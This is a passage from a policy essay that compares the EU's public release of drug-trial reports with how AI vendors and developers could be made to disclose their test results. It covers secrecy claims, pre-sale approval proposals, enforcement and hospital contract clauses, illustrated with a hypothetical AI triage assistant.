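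An army has good reason to keep secret how it chooses targets, and few developers could make it hand over its logs. A contract could instead let an inspector with security clearance read them after a serious incident and tell the developer whether its model had contributed. Hospitals also have reasons to withhold records, such as patients' privacy and the fear of lawsuits. The triage hospital could remove patients' names and send the vendor only the assistant's inputs and outputs, the model version and the nurse's decision. That would usually be enough for the vendor to look for the fault and warn its other customers.

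## How far the comparison with drugs carries over

A buyer that wants an AI vendor's test results is in roughly the same position as Gøtzsche and Jørgensen in 2007, asking for documents that a company calls secret. The method EMA eventually developed for handling secrecy claims would suit AI documents well. But EMA already had the documents, and the conditions that allowed it to obtain them are mostly missing for AI.

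### What would work for AI

The most useful rule to copy is that whoever wants secrecy has to justify it. According to Zemła-Pacud and Lenarczyk, EMA's publication policy requires a company that wants to black out a passage to show what is innovative about it, name the development programme it relates to, and explain how releasing it would harm the company's legitimate economic interest. Companies often could not do this, and EMA rejected about three-quarters of their claims in the first year.

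This procedure would work just as well for a report on software. Suppose the triage vendor gives the hospital a test report with the share of emergencies the software missed among patients over 75 blacked out. The vendor would struggle to name anything innovative about that figure. It could make a better case for withholding the exact wording of its instructions to the model, which a competitor could copy in an afternoon. Going through the report passage by passage would let the hospital see the figure while the instructions stay confidential.

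EMA's experience also suggests that companies rarely need to keep results secret, since the few redactions it accepted mostly protected laboratory methods, future plans and product details. The nearest equivalents in AI are a model's weights, training data and training methods. A rival who learns that an assistant missed 12 heart attacks in 300 can't use that to build a better one. One exception is the evidence on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, much of which the company redacted from METR's study. Nobody has yet counted how many of AI companies' secrecy claims a review like EMA's would accept.

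EMA releases trial reports only after it has decided on the licence, when publication can no longer affect the decision. The EU's Clinical Trials Regulation, in force for new trials since 2022, covers documents that companies file much earlier. Companies upload one version for the public and one for regulators, and can ask to defer publication of some documents, such as the protocol. EMA preferred delay to heavy redaction because redaction would have meant a lot of work for companies and regulators, and because it expected most of the secrets to lose their value in the meantime. Companies cannot defer the study report, which is due within 30 days of the licensing decision. Most AI products have no licensing decision, but the deadline could run from the launch date instead.

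### Where AI differs

Drug companies had to give EMA their trial reports to get a licence. Most AI products go on sale without anyone's approval, and the new laws on the most advanced models mainly require reports, not permission. This is the most important difference because it affects whether the evidence exists at all, and an AI vendor that skips a test has no report to disclose. *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (AI Now Institute, 2024) cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, who has written that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out.

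China shows that a government can require approval for AI. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a report that eleven companies had approval to offer generative AI to the public by September 2023, less than a month after China's rules took effect. However, those rules mostly govern what a chatbot may say.

Trial reports are also easier to compare because they follow a common outline. In 1995 regulators and drug companies from Europe, Japan and the United States agreed on a guideline called E3, which many other countries now use. It sets out where a company should describe changes to the protocol, patients who dropped out, and deaths. If the section on protocol changes is missing, as it was in the Humira reports that EMA first released, a reader can tell even if nobody mentions the cut. AI has no outline as settled as E3. The EU's code of practice prescribes what a model report must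 contain, but two developers can still test for the same danger with different questions and scoring. The lack of a common form matters less than the lack of a licence, and it will probably matter less over time because regulators and large buyers can impose one.

An orlistat capsule sold today has the same active ingredient as those in the trials of the 1990s, so the old reports still describe it, and even a report published four years late can help a doctor. An AI model, the software around it and the way people use it may all change after the sale, so a four-year-old test of a chatbot is mostly of historical interest. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

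Regulators of medical AI are already adapting to products that change after approval. In the United States, a device maker can submit a plan for future changes with its application, and changes within an authorised plan do not need a new application. *AI Medicine Regulation Gets L-Plate Approval Plan* (Mills, 2026) describes a proposal from a commission set up by the UK's medicines regulator. New AI devices would first get a provisional licence, like a learner driver's, and makers would have to prove their devices safe in real use before full approval. Monitoring would continue afterwards. This approach suits a changing product better than a single approval decision does, but it depends on hospitals keeping good records.

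Some AI test results are dangerous to publish because they can help someone get around a safeguard. A drug trial report doesn't carry that risk, though it can embarrass a company or, rarely, identify a patient. The risk is serious for tests of whether a model can help with a cyberattack. It barely matters for the triage assistant, since a list of the heart attacks it missed wouldn't help an attacker.

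One of the moral arguments for openness is weaker for AI. Eichler and colleagues, the regulators who backed the release of trial data in 2012, pointed out that most patients join a trial assuming they are contributing to medical knowledge. Most AI tests have no volunteers whose trust a company could betray, although the argument still applies if a vendor tests its product on patients' records. Eichler and colleagues also suggested releasing data only to researchers who had first submitted a full analysis plan. Requiring such a plan from outside AI testers would make it harder for them to run a hundred tests on a model and report only the most alarming result.

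### Years of exclusive use

Zemła-Pacud and Lenarczyk explain that for eight years, rivals need a drug company's agreement to use its trial data in an EU application for a generic, even if the data are public. The period is ten years for rare-disease medicines. The rule does not bind other countries, so companies feared that rivals would submit copied reports there. But most countries with weak protection for trial data do not ask for a detailed file. Draft guidance in India, for instance, suggested that approval there rests largely on approval in places such as the EU or the United States.

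AI companies have no such right, and can fairly complain about being asked to give up secrecy for nothing. But they would also lose less by disclosing their results. A copied trial report is valuable because the original trials are also evidence about a generic with the same active substance. One developer's test results are weak evidence about another developer's model, and in most countries a competitor couldn't use them to get a licence because none exists. If governments introduced licences, the problem would arise mainly among vendors that build on the same model and want to rely on its developer's tests. A law could then require those vendors to get the developer's agreement, as a generic manufacturer must during the exclusive period.

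### Should AI need approval before sale?

Control over licences gave drug regulators much of their power, so some people want an AI regulator to have the same control. Shibu (2026) reports in *He Helped Create Modern AI* that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, has called for an approval system like the FDA's. According to IT之家's *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026), Hinton said that a drug company has to spend around a billion dollars convincing the FDA before it can sell a new drug, and that AI should face at least the same requirement. In 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked US senators for a licensing agency.

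*Certified Safe* (2024) opens with an American company that in 1937 sold a liquid medicine for strep throat after testing its flavour, appearance and fragrance but not its toxicity. The medicine contained a poison used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. The next year Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. *Certified Safe* argues that AI developers, who in 2024 decided for themselves what to test, were in much the same position as drug makers before that law. It proposes a detailed scheme in which a regulator would have to authorise every very large training run. The regulator would then set requirements for the model, the developer would plan experiments to show that the model met them, and release would depend on the results.

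Supporters expect a bearable burden because few companies can afford to train such models. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) estimates that these companies train one only once or twice a year, and that compliance would cost a small fraction of what they spend on development. The estimate leaves out the updates between big training runs, which a regulator would also have to consider.

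The hardest part is deciding what to test. A drug trial tests whether one product helps with one illness, but people use a language model for almost anything. *Certified Safe* itself names the lack of a specific and complete list of requirements as a major obstacle. The AI Now Institute concludes that drug-style approval fits finished applications best, and that finding every possible harm of an underlying model in advance may be impossible. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), which draws on interviews with 20 experts, nevertheless recommends approval for the models themselves, because risks from them can spread most widely. It also recommends a second approval for applications in high-risk areas.

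The AI Now Institute has the better argument about what a regulator can do today. The regulator could set a minimum share of emergencies that the triage assistant must catch and a maximum rate of false alarms. It could also check the underlying model for a short list of dangers, such as help with biological weapons, and require documentation for the firms that build on it. Those model checks and documentation would be useful, but they would not certify the model as safe in the way a licence certifies a drug for a particular illness.

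Opponents are more worried about the drawbacks of requiring approval before sale. Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, whom AI Now Institute quotes, fear that it would lead to technological stagnation and that the United States would lose its lead. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) argues that if a smaller market such as the UK imposed strict rules alone, developers might leave, and British users would lose the benefits of AI without the world becoming much safer. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which supports approval, concedes that a high cost of compliance could protect big companies from smaller rivals.

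The FDA's history offers evidence for both sides. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that a 1962 tightening of US drug law had more than halved the number of new drugs reaching the market, though other researchers have attributed much of the fall to other causes. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* notes that the FDA's median review time later fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9, while the number of approvals rose. The improvement followed a 1992 law that let the agency charge companies fees and hire more reviewers. The drawback is that these fees fund 65% of the FDA's work, by a 2022 estimate that AI Now Institute cites, and the agency has to report to the companies on how it spends them.

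Approval does not guarantee good evidence either. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) could link only 34 of the AI devices on the US market to registered prospective trials. One reason is that a maker can often get clearance by showing that its device resembles an older one. An approval law for AI would have to state what evidence it requires, or vendors would supply as little as the regulator accepted.

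Congress has been considering something weaker than drug approval. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that negotiators were drafting a bill to let the government block certain models it judged unsafe, subject to challenge in federal court. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) adds that senators were debating whether the commerce secretary could request proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. A drug maker must prove its case before it can sell the drug, whereas under a power to block, a model could presumably go on sale unless the government acted in time. A coalition letter from ARI (2026) and other groups asked the Senate for binding standards set by the government and mandatory independent audits, because companies decide how much to disclose when transparency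 is voluntary.

An American approval law would also have to withstand legal challenges. The AI Now Institute warns that since the Supreme Court's 2024 *Loper Bright* decision, judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, so Congress would need to spell out the regulator's powers. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that approval regulation would be constitutional.

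### What a law or contract could change

Legislation or negotiation could remove some of the differences between drugs and AI, but others come from the technology and would partly remain under any law.

| Difference from drugs | What could narrow it | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| No approval before sale | A licensing law, or a contract that makes payment depend on evidence | No complete list of what to test in a general-purpose model |
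| No settled report format | A standard form from regulators or large buyers | Tests that measure different things under the same name |
| The product changes | Duties to give notice and retest | Results that go out of date quickly |
| Some results help attackers | Delayed release, or confidential review by an auditor | Details that stay dangerous until someone fixes the flaw |
| No exclusive use of test data | A law that makes rivals get consent before relying on the data | Very little |

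The first row matters most to a buyer, because a buyer can impose a small version of drug approval on its own. The triage hospital could refuse to switch on or pay for the assistant until the vendor delivered its test results and the assistant passed the hospital's own trial. One hospital can keep a vendor out of only its own emergency department, but a purchasing group could keep the vendor out of hundreds by writing the same condition into every contract.

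### A right that nobody enforces

The failure most likely to recur is that buyers and regulators win a right to evidence but cannot use it. A legislature can create the right in a single vote, but using it takes yearly funding for people to request the documents, read them and pursue companies that do not reply. That work is easy to postpone when money is short, because patients and voters do not notice a missing report. EMA, for example, suspended its publication policy when it had to move to Amsterdam.

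Delay would do more damage with AI than with drugs. The EMA took a median of 43 weeks to complete Doshi and Jefferson's requests. If major models appear about every 110 days, as Gomez and colleagues found, two more would come out during that wait. AI buyers and regulators therefore need deadlines in days or weeks, tied to each product update.

An AI regulator also needs enough staff. The Ada Lovelace Institute wants it to have funding at least comparable to that of regulators in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. In the UK, the aviation regulator had more than 1,000 staff and revenue of £140 million, and the nuclear regulator had about 700 staff and £90 million. Only a few hundred people worldwide worked full-time on outside AI safety evaluation at the end of 2025, so even a well-funded AI regulator could not quickly grow to the size of Britain's aviation authority.

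Penalties have to cost a company more than disclosure would. Many sponsors ignored the US deadline for posting trial results in the years the FDA did not enforce it. The AI Now Institute observes that large technology firms budget for fines, and considers the power to keep a product off the market a much stronger threat.

A hospital's contract can have the same weakness. A clause that says the vendor "will provide test results on request" sets no deadline and no consequence for missing one, and it relies on somebody at the hospital remembering to ask. A stronger clause would make the results due ten working days before each update and name the clinician who will read them. It would also let the hospital stay on the old version and withhold the monthly fee until the results arrive. If the clinician has only half a day a month for this, the hospital should ask for a page of results on its own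 kind of patients and leave the vendor's full test file to an auditor.
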